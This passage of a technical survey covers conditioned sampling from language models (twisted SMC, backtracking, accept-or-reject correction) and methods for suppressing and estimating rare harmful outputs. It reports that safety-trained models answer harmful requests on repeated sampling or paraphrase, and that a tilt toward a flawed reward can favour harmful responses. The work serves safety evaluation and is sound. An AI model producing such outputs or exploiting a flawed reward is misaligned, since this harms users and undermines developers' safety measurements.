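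The pattern is stronger for filling gaps. PPO and SIXO are about equally far from the target in KL(q‖σ), but PPO's KL(σ‖q) is nearly twice as large. The difference is 6.64, so a typical correct filler is about 760 times less likely under PPO than under SIXO. This may be partly because PPO learned only from its own samples, while SIXO had exact samples from the target. On one-star reviews, PPO was worse in both directions and varied a lot between training runs, so that task provides little evidence about dropped modes.

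The divergences for filling gaps also correspond to visible differences in the text. In one example, the given ending was "others and make them feel safe". Distributional policy gradients produced "Mia loved to help" before it, while contrastive twist learning produced "Mia liked to", which doesn't fit.

Zhao and colleagues also raised the classifier's probability to the tenth power to get more strongly toxic stories. They couldn't draw exact samples from this target, so they could only show an example, a story about a girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to hospital. The classifier rated it 88% likely to be toxic, probably because of words such as "suck", "hurt" and "cry". The sampler worked as intended, since the target was defined by the classifier's rating.

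### Hand-written twists and larger models

Loula and colleagues apply SMC to models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, without training any twists. Their potentials are programs that can also check unfinished text. Fast checks, such as whether the text so far obeys a grammar, mask invalid tokens in the proposal. Slower checks, such as running the finished lines of a Python program to see whether they crash, act as twists. For Python, the particles advance a whole line at a time, so that the sampler compares them at points where the check is informative.

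The weights undo the distortion from masking. With a masked proposal, p₀/q equals the share of probability that the mask leaves. In the earlier example, that share was 2% after "Sure" and 98% after "Sorry". Weighting the particles by these shares reduces the proportion of "Sure" openings from 50% to 2%, exactly as conditioning does.

With ten particles, scores improved on all four tasks:

| Task | Base model | SMC |
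|---|---|---|
| Writing a planning goal in a formal language | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Designing molecules (drug-likeness score) | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Writing data-science code | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Writing database queries | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Much of this gain comes from the checks, which a simpler method could also apply to finished responses. To isolate the effect of resampling, Loula and colleagues compared SMC with a version that used the same checks and weights but never resampled. On three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth of the particles did at least as well.

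They also estimated how close each method came to the target, using one representative problem per task. By this measure, leaving out the weight correction made the output clearly worse on all four problems, and resampling improved it on two. They conclude that the answers get better because the method approximates the target better. However, their measure was based on KL(q‖σ), so missing modes would barely affect it. Golowich and colleagues found more mixed results in mathematics, where SMC beat choosing the best of 32 finished answers on most problems, but more accurate twists didn't go with more correct answers.

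*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* applies the method to small models acting as language tutors, whose next message must contain a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". The hand-written twist is a quick text search for likely cues, and a full grammatical analysis checks each finished message. With eight particles, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the right construction 98% of the time, up from 58% with one particle. The best earlier result was 96%, from a model 140 times larger.

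Checking only finished messages, without steering them during generation, gave 82% with eight attempts and 91% with 32. The hand-written twist clearly helps, but much of the improvement comes from having several attempts. Harder combinations remained difficult. When a message had to contain six constructions, an 8-billion-parameter model included 68% of them on average with 32 particles, compared with 38% with one.

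The tutor always sends the particle with the highest weight instead of drawing one at random in proportion to the weights. This is sensible because a tutor needs one good message, but it means that its messages aren't guaranteed to follow the conditioned distribution, even with unlimited particles.

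## Correcting the errors with more computation

A sampler that follows a learned twist token by token can't change earlier tokens, so small errors in the twist can leave it far from the target by the end of a long response. We can reduce this error by training a better twist, or by keeping the same twist and spending more computation on each response. The extra computation can be used to run many particles, let the sampler delete tokens, or test whole responses against each other. All three methods can provably get as close to the target as we like, if the twist isn't too bad and the judge scores finished responses exactly.

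The earlier example used two-letter strings with exactly one c and a twist that overrates c. A sampler that follows this twist starts the string with c 60% of the time, compared with 50% in the target.

### Many particles

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses weights to correct the twist's errors. In the example, if the twist chooses the letters, the last weight is 0.89 for responses that start with c and 1.33 for the others. The returned response starts with c 52.6% of the time with four particles and 51.0% of the time with ten.

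Golowich and colleagues prove a general bound for SMC with the base model as the proposal. With K particles, the total variation distance between the returned response's distribution and the target is at most

√(T² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / K).

C_act is the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any next token. For the abc model that must avoid c, it is 1.5. C_χ² measures the twist's error on the target's prefixes. At each prefix length, the error is the average of ψ/h times the average of h/ψ, minus 1, and C_χ² is the largest of these errors. It is 0 for a twist that is exact up to a constant factor. For a twist that overrates half of the target's prefixes by a factor of 2 relative to the other half, it is 0.125, and for a factor of about 5.8 it is 1.

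The bound therefore allows for a fairly bad twist, but it requires a huge number of particles. For T = 100, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1, guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.1 takes 4 million particles. Below 40,000 particles the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless. Most of the experiments in the same paper used 32 particles.

Some of the error comes from resampling and would remain even with an exact twist. Golowich and colleagues show this with a base model that generates random bits and a potential that doubles with every 1. In the target, each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. SMC with ten particles and the exact twist generates a 1 with probability 65.1% instead of 66.7%, because the more particles draw a 1 at the same step, the fewer copies each of them gets on average. By my calculation from the resulting binomial distributions, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.13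 for 100 bits and 0.9 for 10,000.

The number of particles has to grow at least as fast as √T to keep the distance small. But the general bound is pessimistic here, since it requires roughly 800,000 particles to guarantee the distance of 0.13 that ten particles achieve.

A single particle that follows an exact twist makes no error, so Golowich and colleagues modified SMC to keep this advantage. Their version picks one of the current particles at random, adds a token from the base model, and keeps the result with a probability proportional to ψ(xv)/ψ(x). It repeats this until it has K new particles. A particle's survival no longer depends on what the others drew. The distance is at most T × √(C_χ²/K), which is zero for an exact twist even when K is 1. With the earlier numbers, a distance of 0.1 still requires a million particles.

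The error shrinks much faster if the sampler returns its response only with a probability proportional to the run's estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. This gives each run the weight required for the right proportions. With this change, if the twist is within a constant factor of h on every prefix, the number of particles has to grow only slightly faster than T, and each halving of the error adds a fixed number of particles instead of quadrupling the total.

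### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues work on one response at a time and let the sampler delete its last token. Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk over prefixes. At an unfinished prefix x, every possible move has a weight:

- deleting the last token has weight ψ(x);
- adding the token v has weight p₀(v | x)ψ(xv).

The sampler chooses each move with probability proportional to that move's weight. It can't delete from an empty response, and deletion is the only move available from a finished one. At every step it also has a 50% chance of staying where it is, because otherwise it would alternate between odd and even lengths.

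If the twist is exact, the weights for adding a token sum to ψ(x), so the sampler is as likely to delete a token as to add one. If the twist is too high at x, the sum is smaller than ψ(x), so the sampler is more likely to delete a token than to add one.

If we multiply all the weights at each prefix x by p₀(x), adding v to x has weight p₀(xv)ψ(xv), and so does deleting v from xv. Each link between neighbouring prefixes therefore has the same weight in both directions, so in the long run the walk visits each prefix in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished response s has only one link, with weight p₀(s)ψ(s). If an exact judge supplies ψ(s), this weight is p₀(s)φ(s), and the walk visits finished responses in the target's proportions. Errors in the twist at unfinished prefixes change only how much time the walk spends there and how quickly it approaches its long-run proportions.

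In the two-letter example, the walk's first letter is c 60% of the time, but it deletes a c 53% of the time and an a or a b 43% of the time. The first finished response it reaches starts with c 55% of the time. If the walk continues long enough, this share falls to the correct 50%.

For their main theorem, Rohatgi and colleagues assume that the twist is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of h on every prefix, where ε_V doesn't have to shrink as responses get longer. To get within a distance δ of the target, the walk needs about T²(1 + ε_V)⁴ × log(1/δ) steps, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. It may then stop at an unfinished prefix, and its chance of stopping at a finished response is only guaranteed to be at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)T), which is one in 1,600 for T = 100 and ε_V = 1. Repeating the walk until it succeeds takes about T³ steps, though pausing longer at finished responses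 reduces this to about T². These steps have to happen one after another, whereas SMC can extend all its particles in parallel and needs only T rounds.

Golowich and colleagues prove that VGB visits the same random collection of prefixes as a variant of SMC in which each particle independently receives a random number of successors.

A learned twist is unlikely to be accurate on every prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result for twists that are accurate on average. They assume that the averages of ψ/h and h/ψ over the target's prefixes are at most 1 + ε_V, and no longer need an exact judge. VGB then gives each response at least δ/(48T(1 + ε_V)²) of its target probability, except for responses that together make up a fraction δ of the target. For T = 100, ε_V = 1 and δ = 0.1, that minimum fraction is 1/192,000. This guarantee rules out losing most of the target completely,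 but the output distribution can still be far from the target. Under the same assumption about averages, SMC with an exact judge and enough particles gets close to the target in total variation distance.

The guarantees depend on these averages being over the target's prefixes. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes T random bits and the potential is zero unless the first half are all 0. One secret string has at least half of the target's probability, but the twist ignores the secret in the second half of the response. This twist is almost perfect on average over the base model's prefixes, because the base model hardly ever writes so many zeros, but it doesn't help a sampler find the secret string. Training a twist to predict the outcomes of the base model's own responses keeps the error small on average over the base model's prefixes, so low training error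 isn't enough for any of these guarantees.

### Tests of backtracking on language models

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped each walk at the first finished response. This saves time, but it can bias the output, as in the two-letter example.

The first experiment used a small transformer trained to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, with round brackets making up only 20%. The model was asked to continue a string of 16 round brackets, an unusual beginning on which it made many more mistakes. A twist was trained on 10,000 continuations, and VGB was compared with two methods that generate several candidate blocks of text and use the twist to choose one. Across a range of block lengths and numbers of candidates, no version of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers. On 12 other unusual beginnings, with exact scores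 for finished strings, VGB came closer to the target than following the twist did, once the twist had some training. It also needed fewer queries than rejection sampling.

In the second task, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write valid test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the target's distribution of test-case lengths better than following the twist did, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The difference is just over two standard errors, so it is only moderately strong evidence. The two methods matched the types of object in the test cases about equally well, and about 37% of each method's outputs were distinct.

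A third task, writing sentences without the letter "e", used no training. The twist was 0 once an "e" had appeared and otherwise α raised to the number of tokens remaining, where α is a guess at the chance of adding one more token without an "e". The value of α doesn't affect hard masking, because it cancels, but it determines how often VGB deletes a token. Over a broad range of α values, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking. VGB generally took more computation than following the twist.

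### An accept-or-reject test on whole responses

Zhu and Lu correct the sampler with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The sampler follows the twist to write a complete response s and calculates its importance weight, W(s) = p₀(s)φ(s)/q(s), where q(s) is the probability of writing s by following the twist. It then writes a second response independently and replaces the first with probability W(new)/W(current), or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. It repeats this step several times and returns the response it holds at the end. For a yes-or-no property, an unacceptable response has weight zero, so the sampler never replaces an acceptable response with an unacceptable one.

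In the two-letter example, responses that start with c have two-thirds the weight of the others. The sampler always accepts a move from "ca" to "ac", but accepts the reverse only two-thirds of the time. The share of responses that start with c falls from 60% to 52% after one test and 50.4% after two.

Each test here removes 80% of the remaining error. In general, if the target gives no response more than M times its probability under q, each test multiplies the total variation distance by at most 1 − 1/M. In the example, M is 1.25, so this factor is 0.2.

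Calculating q(s) exactly requires a sum over every possible next token, or over every possible next sentence if the sampler adds a sentence at a time. Zhu and Lu avoid this by drawing a limited number of candidates from the base model at each step and choosing one in proportion to its twist. They use the candidates' average twist in place of the full sum. The test remains exact because the weight accounts for the candidates the sampler drew.

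Their guarantee requires the Bellman error at each token to be at most of order 1/T and neighbouring twist values to differ by at most a factor of L. The total work is then about L × T³, multiplied by logarithmic factors, and grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. They calculate that VGB takes a similar amount of work under the same assumptions, but their version of VGB requires an advance estimate of how much the twist can rise in one step.

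The same test can correct a fine-tuned model, where SMC's intermediate weights don't help. In this case, q is the model's own distribution. But M can be very large. If fine-tuning has made one kind of harmless answer 1,000 times rarer than it is in the target, M is at least 1,000, and it may take thousands of tests before such answers appear in the right proportion.

### When correction takes exponential time

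Zhu and Lu also prove that no method can correct every twist quickly. They consider samplers that can draw next tokens from the base model and look up the twist for any prefix. If the twist can disagree with its average one token later by a factor of up to 1 + ε, then in the worst case, getting within a distance of 1/3 of the target takes a number of steps that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Leaving out the constant factor, this gives:

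| Error per token | T = 100 | T = 300 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 7.3 | 760 |
| 10% | 570 | 2 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10²⁷ |

Their upper bound for ordinary SMC grows even faster. For T = 100, L = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is about 12 million particles when the error per token is 1%, and about 10²⁹ when the error is 10%.

This is consistent with the theorem for VGB, which allows the twist to be wrong by a factor of two on every prefix and still needs only about T³ steps. The reason is that ε is a local error and ε_V is a global one. Local errors of 10% in the same direction multiply to a factor of about 3 × 10¹² over 300 tokens, so such a twist badly violates VGB's assumption. If the twist is 10% too high at every second token and exact at the others, neighbouring values still disagree by about 10%, but the errors never accumulate and VGB works well.

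The polynomial guarantees therefore all assume, in some form, that errors don't accumulate beyond a constant factor. A Bellman error of at most 1/T ensures this, because (1 + 1/T)^T is always less than 2.72. For a response of 300 tokens, this limit is about 0.3% per token, which is hard for a learned network to meet.

Golowich and colleagues prove another limit for methods that, like SMC, choose which particles to keep without using twist values from later tokens. It applies even if the twist is within a constant factor of h everywhere. The twist values may not show whether an early token was a good choice until much later. Until then, the particles must either all follow one option or be split between the options, which leaves fewer for the next uncertain choice. The number of particles therefore has to grow with the response length T, though the proven rate, log T/(4 log log T), is very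 slow. VGB avoids this limit because it can return to the early token once the later values are available.

### Does a more accurate twist help?

The theory is hard to test because the true values h are normally unknown. Golowich and colleagues avoided this problem by using one language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two prompts. They used the model's distribution under one prompt as the base model and its distribution under the other as the target. The exact twist for a prefix is then the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and both distributions are easy to sample from.

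In one experiment, both prompts asked for the same short scene, such as a dragon negotiating peace with the last human kingdom. The researchers distorted the twist towards a different style, such as a news article, with the distortion fading away by the last token. They tested 50 styles with 64-token responses and 32 particles. SMC's sampling error was larger when the twist's distribution over prefixes was further from the target's, with a correlation of 0.81. In another experiment, the twist was exact but the target varied, and SMC did worse on targets further from the base model. Both results fit the theory. SMC also improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and it consistently beat both weighting without resampling and choosing the best of several complete responses.

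These experiments measured sampling error by comparing the average log-probabilities, under the two prompts, of responses from SMC and from the target distribution. Quite different distributions can have the same averages, so this is a weaker test than total variation distance. The estimated values of C_χ² were far larger than the number of particles, so the bound can't explain how well SMC worked.

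The results were different in mathematics, where SMC did better than choosing the best of 32 finished answers in tests that included Math500, a set of 500 problems. The base model was Qwen2.5 with about a billion parameters, and the twist came from a 7-billion-parameter network trained to score partial solutions. SMC resampled after blocks of up to 64 tokens, which reduced T from as many as 2,048 steps to about 32, although C_act can be much larger for a block than for a token.

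Golowich and colleagues then made the twist's scores more or less extreme and compared the results on ten problems. A larger estimated C_χ² often went with more correct answers, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. They suspect that more extreme scores are better at eliminating wrong partial solutions but also eliminate some unusual correct ones. Losing those matters little if the user needs only one correct answer. For a chatbot conditioned on harmlessness, the same effect could raise the share of responses that pass the judge while removing some kinds of harmless answer altogether.

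## Conditioning on failure to suppress and count rare bad outputs

We can also condition a model on producing a bad response, rather than a good one as we have so far. Developers can use the resulting samples to train the model not to write such responses, or to estimate how often it writes them.

Let p be the current model, which has usually had some safety training, and let f be the probability that its response to a given prompt fails. The model conditioned on failure is

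σ_fail(s) = p(s) × fail(s) / f,

where fail(s) is 1 if the response fails and 0 otherwise. This is the usual formula for the target with the potential reversed. The failure rate f takes the place of the normalising constant Z, so estimating a failure rate is the same problem as estimating Z for a very rare property.

### Why training stops reducing rare failures

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model writes that response. Otherwise the probability can fall only indirectly, because other responses become more likely or because the model generalises from similar responses. As training succeeds, bad responses become rare in the samples, and so do direct corrections. With 80 responses per update and a failure rate of one in 10,000, a failure appears about once every 125 updates.

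Progress would slow even without sampling noise. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, its log-odds of failing, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When the failure rate f is small, the gradient of the average reward is proportional to f. A given small change in the log-odds also changes f by an amount proportional to f, so f falls at a rate proportional to f². Reducing f from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore takes ten times as long as reducing it from 1% to 0.1%.

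Developers can penalize failures more heavily in the reward, but this usually lowers average performance somewhat. It also has little effect on failures that the model no longer produces during training.

### Sampling failures in order to suppress them

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* proposes a method called RePULSe, which keeps finding failures as they become rare. It trains a second language model, the proposal q, to write low-reward responses. The proposal's target is proportional to

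p(s) × exp(−β·reward(s)),

which is a tilt in the wrong direction. It favours responses that score badly but that the current model is still fairly likely to write. The target changes along with p, so the proposal keeps moving on to whichever failures are now most likely. In limited tests, a fixed target based on the original model did worse. Conditioning on a reward below a threshold also did worse, perhaps because a batch with no response below the threshold gives the proposal nothing to learn from.

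The proposal is trained with a version of contrastive twist learning. Its mass-covering loss suits the purpose because the method can't suppress a kind of failure that the proposal never generates. Distributional policy gradients did worse in the larger tests. When all the proposal's responses to a prompt were identical, policy gradients made that response more likely, while the two terms of the contrastive update cancelled out.

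Importance weights correct for the remaining difference between the proposal and its target. The current model then moves in the direction

(average of (reward(s) − b) × ∇log p(s) over responses from p) − α × (average of ∇log p(s) over responses from the target).

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, where b is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The second term lowers the probability of bad responses, and α sets its strength.

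If the target is σ_fail, the second average is exactly the gradient of log f. Training then maximises the average reward minus α × log f, so cutting failures from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the second part of this objective by as much as cutting them from 10% to 1%. In the model with one adjustable number, the extra term makes f fall at a rate of about αf, so every tenfold reduction takes about the same time. RePULSe's graded target has a similar effect, because its second term is the gradient of the log of the average of exp(−β·reward).

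The researchers also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad samples, using the average reward of those samples as the baseline b. This raised the probability of bad responses that scored above the average, and the model soon learned to write them.

### How well RePULSe works

The first test was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Two standard algorithms, including PPO, reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first but hardly at all later. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward, which is unsurprising because such rare outputs barely affect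 the average.

The larger tests used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model writing up to 100. Both were trained on 20,000 prompts, a mix of ordinary requests and attempts to elicit harmful answers. A response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below a low threshold. The tests compared this failure rate with the average reward minus the KL penalty, which measures how close a model is to the usual tilted target.

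RePULSe gave a better trade-off between the two. For the smaller model, this advantage appeared among settings with low failure rates. RePULSe also appeared to make the models more resistant to an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the prompt, although this test used only ten prompts. Because the same reward model was used to train the models and to classify outputs as bad, these results don't show how often a person would have found the outputs harmful.

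RePULSe samples from two models at every step. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave each method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe updated the main model half as often as the others. This mattered little because they used strong KL penalties, which brought training close to convergence. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could still beat the other methods when all made the same number of passes through the data, but it fell far behind when the others made twice as many. The researchers expect RePULSe to beat them with enough computation, but they haven't tested this.

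They also warn that failures may be harder to find at larger scale, especially if the original model already fails so rarely that the proposal gets little signal. This could be a serious obstacle for frontier models, which have had extensive safety training. At that scale, the proposal would itself be a capable model trained to behave badly, which could do harm if someone stole or released it.

### Counting failures by ordinary sampling

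The evaluation of the 1-billion-parameter model used 10,000 responses per training run, which is too few to measure failure rates far below one in 10,000. If a model fails with probability f, the chance that n responses contain no failure is (1 − f)^n. This chance is 5% when f is about 3/n, so after n responses without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails less than once in a million responses takes about 3 million responses without a failure. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 million responses.

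Tests with one response per prompt can therefore miss a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the training. They first took one response per request, always choosing the likeliest next token, and then sampled 10,000 responses per request. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response:

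| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge was another language model, and its mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 responses. If it had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless response, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The two lowest figures show that the judge's error rate on those models' responses was below that for most requests, but its mistakes may still account for some of the increase.

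### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate of a model p by drawing n responses from a proposal distribution q that fails much more often, then averaging their weights. A failure s has weight p(s)/q(s), and every other response has weight zero. If q makes a failure 1,000 times as likely as p does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

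The ideal proposal is σ_fail, the model conditioned on failure. Every response from it is a failure with weight p(s)/σ_fail(s) = f, so one sample would give f exactly. But calculating that weight requires knowing f, the number we want to estimate, so practical methods approximate σ_fail.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of such an approximation into two parts. If the proposal fails with probability r, the variance of the estimate divided by f² is

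(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first part is large if the proposal rarely fails. In the second, D measures how much the proportions of different failures differ between the proposal and the model. It is the average of (σ_fail(s)/q(s | failure) − 1)² over the proposal's failures, so it is zero if the proportions match. With matching proportions and r = 1/2, 100 samples give a standard error of 10%, however small f is. The proposal must therefore make failures common while preserving their relative probabilities, as conditioning does.

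### How much importance sampling saves

Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe variant of the model under test. They choose the variant that minimises the mass-covering divergence from σ_fail, which they estimate on a tenth of the requests. Some candidates mix their next-token probabilities with the original model's, and others generate only the first few tokens before the original model continues. Both adjustments keep the importance weights from varying too much.

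For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples from the proposal agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate failure rates near one in 10,000 from 500 responses, a sample size at which ordinary sampling would find no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for two other faults, flattering agreement with the user and made-up facts, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

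These checks don't cover much rarer failures. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary responses has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no observed failures from the comparison. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the sets of prompts were small.

The failure rates depended heavily on wording, so even an accurate rate for one prompt can be a poor predictor of the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 paraphrases of almost every request. The estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 28% for the paraphrase "What is the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances?" Ordinary sampling confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates quickly produced harmful responses.

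To predict the worst case over new prompts, they estimated rates for 30% of the paraphrases and used the distribution of those rates to calculate how likely the highest rate among n further prompts was to exceed a given threshold. The predictions matched the rates for the other 70% well. But the split was random, so most of the "new" prompts were paraphrases of requests that the first group also covered.

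Yang and colleagues test much rarer events, with probabilities down to one in a billion. They train the proposal with a score that rewards progress towards the event and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The score doesn't have to define the event, so training can begin before the proposal has produced an example of it.

Most of the events studied are the appearance of a particular word, because the true probability of such an event can be calculated accurately. At each position in an ordinary response, the model gives the probability that the word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, or until the response ends, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, and even responses without the word contribute to it. This method doesn't work for harmfulness, because the judge needs to see the text.

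The table shows the number of samples from GPT-2 Small needed to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs. The last column divides the computation ordinary sampling needs by the computation the new method needs, including training the proposal. The last row averages over ten words.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Importance samples | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
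| "the", "was", "and" in that order, 10 tokens | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order, 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "connect" in any order, 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| One rare word, 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

For the most common event, training the proposal means the method takes about 59 times as much compute as ordinary sampling. The method is worth using only for rare events, and it helps less when an event can happen in several different ways. With just 128 samples after training, estimates for single words rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of runs. These estimates are crude, but they can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

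Savings were generally smaller on Gemma-2, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues tested only on short outputs for these word events. They point out that there is no benchmark yet of realistic failures with accurately known probabilities, so nobody can check whether the method is as accurate for failures such as an AI agent deleting a database.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

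Suppose a model fails once in a million responses, with probability 10⁻⁷ for failures of kind A and 9 × 10⁻⁷ for kind B. A proposal produces A half the time but B only once in 100,000 responses. A run of 1,000 samples then contains about 500 failures of kind A, each with weight 2 × 10⁻⁷, and usually none of kind B. The resulting estimate is about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true probability.

About one run in 100 contains a failure of kind B. Its weight of 0.09 raises that run's estimate to about 90 times the true rate. The average over all runs is exactly right, but 99% of runs give estimates that are far too low. These low estimates agree closely, so repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the problem. By the variance formula, reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 8 million samples from this proposal.

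Because the estimate is unbiased and never negative, it can exceed 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of runs. Otherwise, its average would be too high. A developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate. A safety claim needs an upper limit on the true rate, but no similar argument provides one. For example, Angell and colleagues estimate a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 on one request, but the true rate could be many times higher if their method missed a kind of failure.

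The usual diagnostics can miss the same failures. Yang and colleagues adjust the strength of their penalty by monitoring the effective sample size, but they warn that it can look healthy while whole kinds of failure are missing. They also found it impractical to minimise D directly, because its largest contributions come from failures that the proposal almost never writes. A typical batch therefore makes D look small when it is large. They instead penalise the mode-seeking divergence KL(q‖p), which they can measure well from the proposal's own samples. This penalty discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few failures, but it can't restore a kind of failure that the training score neglects.

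They therefore recommend a score that is too broad rather than too narrow. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, a score for the delete command alone also favours harmless deletions and failed attempts. This wastes samples, but applying the exact definition of the event later removes them. A score that favours only one way of gaining permissions could miss failures that use any other way.

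As a further check, the developer can calculate the weight p(s)/q(s) of any failure that ordinary testing turns up. In the example, one failure of kind B would have a weight 450,000 times as large as the weights in a typical run, which would show that the proposal was missing something.

### Bounds that hold with certainty

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower limit on the failure rate that doesn't depend on luck in sampling. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The model gives the exact probability of each branch, and a judge checks the text so far. They assume that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. When the search finds a harmful prefix, it adds the prefix's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch, so it never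 counts a response twice.

The total covers only some of the ways to fail, so it is a lower bound on the true failure rate however the search chooses its branches. Nazeri and colleagues use a rule of thumb that favours likely prefixes with signs of harmfulness in the model's internal state. If the rule is poor, the bound is weak but still correct. More computation can only raise the bound.

The tests used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Phi-4, with responses of up to 128 tokens. In most tests, the judge was a list of forbidden words. With a limit of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling usually found no failures, while the search usually proved that the failure rate was above zero. On one prompt, the lower bound on the failure rate reached about 1.3 in a million.

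But the bounds can be extremely loose, because harmful content can be worded in a vast number of ways, each very unlikely. On one prompt, 8.6% of the sampled responses from the 8-billion-parameter model failed, while the proven lower bound was 4 × 10⁻⁹. A search that finds 1,000 harmful prefixes with a probability of 10⁻¹² each proves only that the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁹. The method can therefore show that a model can fail, and give examples, but its bound is a poor estimate of how often the model fails.

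A guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate would be more useful for safety, but it is much harder to get from the tree. Every unexplored branch might be harmful, so the failure rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1 minus the total probability of the complete responses that the judge has found harmless. To prove a rate below one in a million, the search would have to list harmless responses that together make up more than 99.9999% of the probability.

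Nazeri and colleagues therefore take their upper bounds from ordinary sampling, using a 95% interval that splits the permitted error between its two ends. With no failures in n responses, the upper bound is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. Their upper bounds were between about 4% and 28% because the small token budget allowed only about 11 to 95 responses per test.

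## Whether the condition is the property people want

A sampler with no error in its twists, weights or training draws responses exactly from the base model's distribution conditioned on the judge accepting them. People want the distribution conditioned on the response being safe, and better inference does not narrow the gap between the two.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a judge mistakenly accepts 2% of harmful responses and rejects 5% of safe ones. On an ordinary prompt, 500 of every 10,000 responses from the base model might be harmful. The judge accepts 10 of those and 9,025 of the 9,500 safe responses, so conditioning on its approval cuts the share of harmful responses from 5% to 0.11%. On a prompt where 90% of the base model's responses are harmful, the same judge accepts 180 harmful responses and 950 safe ones out of every 10,000, so about 16% of the conditioned model's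 responses are harmful.

The odds form of Bayes' rule explains the difference. Conditioning multiplies the odds of harm by 0.02/0.95, or 1/47.5, on every prompt. This reduction is enough when the odds start at 1 to 19, but not when they start at 9 to 1.

| Harmful share, base model | Harmful share, conditioned model |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 68% |

To get the 90% prompt down to 0.1%, the judge could miss only about one harmful response in 9,500.

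Running the same judge again doesn't help if it always gives the same verdict on a given response, because the harmful responses that remain are the ones it misses. For the same reason, a developer who tests the conditioned model with that judge will measure a failure rate of zero. A second judge with the same error rates and independent mistakes would reduce the share of harmful responses from 16% to 0.4%, but two classifiers trained on similar data probably make many of the same mistakes.

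### Tilting towards a flawed reward

A yes-or-no judge at least treats all accepted responses alike. A graded reward can rank a harmful response above every safe one, and a tilt then actively favours it. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image-generating models, gives the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs under the tilted optimum. In the notation used here it is

σ(s)/σ(s′) = p₀(s)/p₀(s′) × exp(β·(reward(s) − reward(s′))).

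Suppose one kind of harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the base model but receives a reward 0.2 higher than the safe responses, which all receive the same reward. Its share of responses is 0.005% at β = 20, 2.2% at β = 50 and 99.8% at β = 100.

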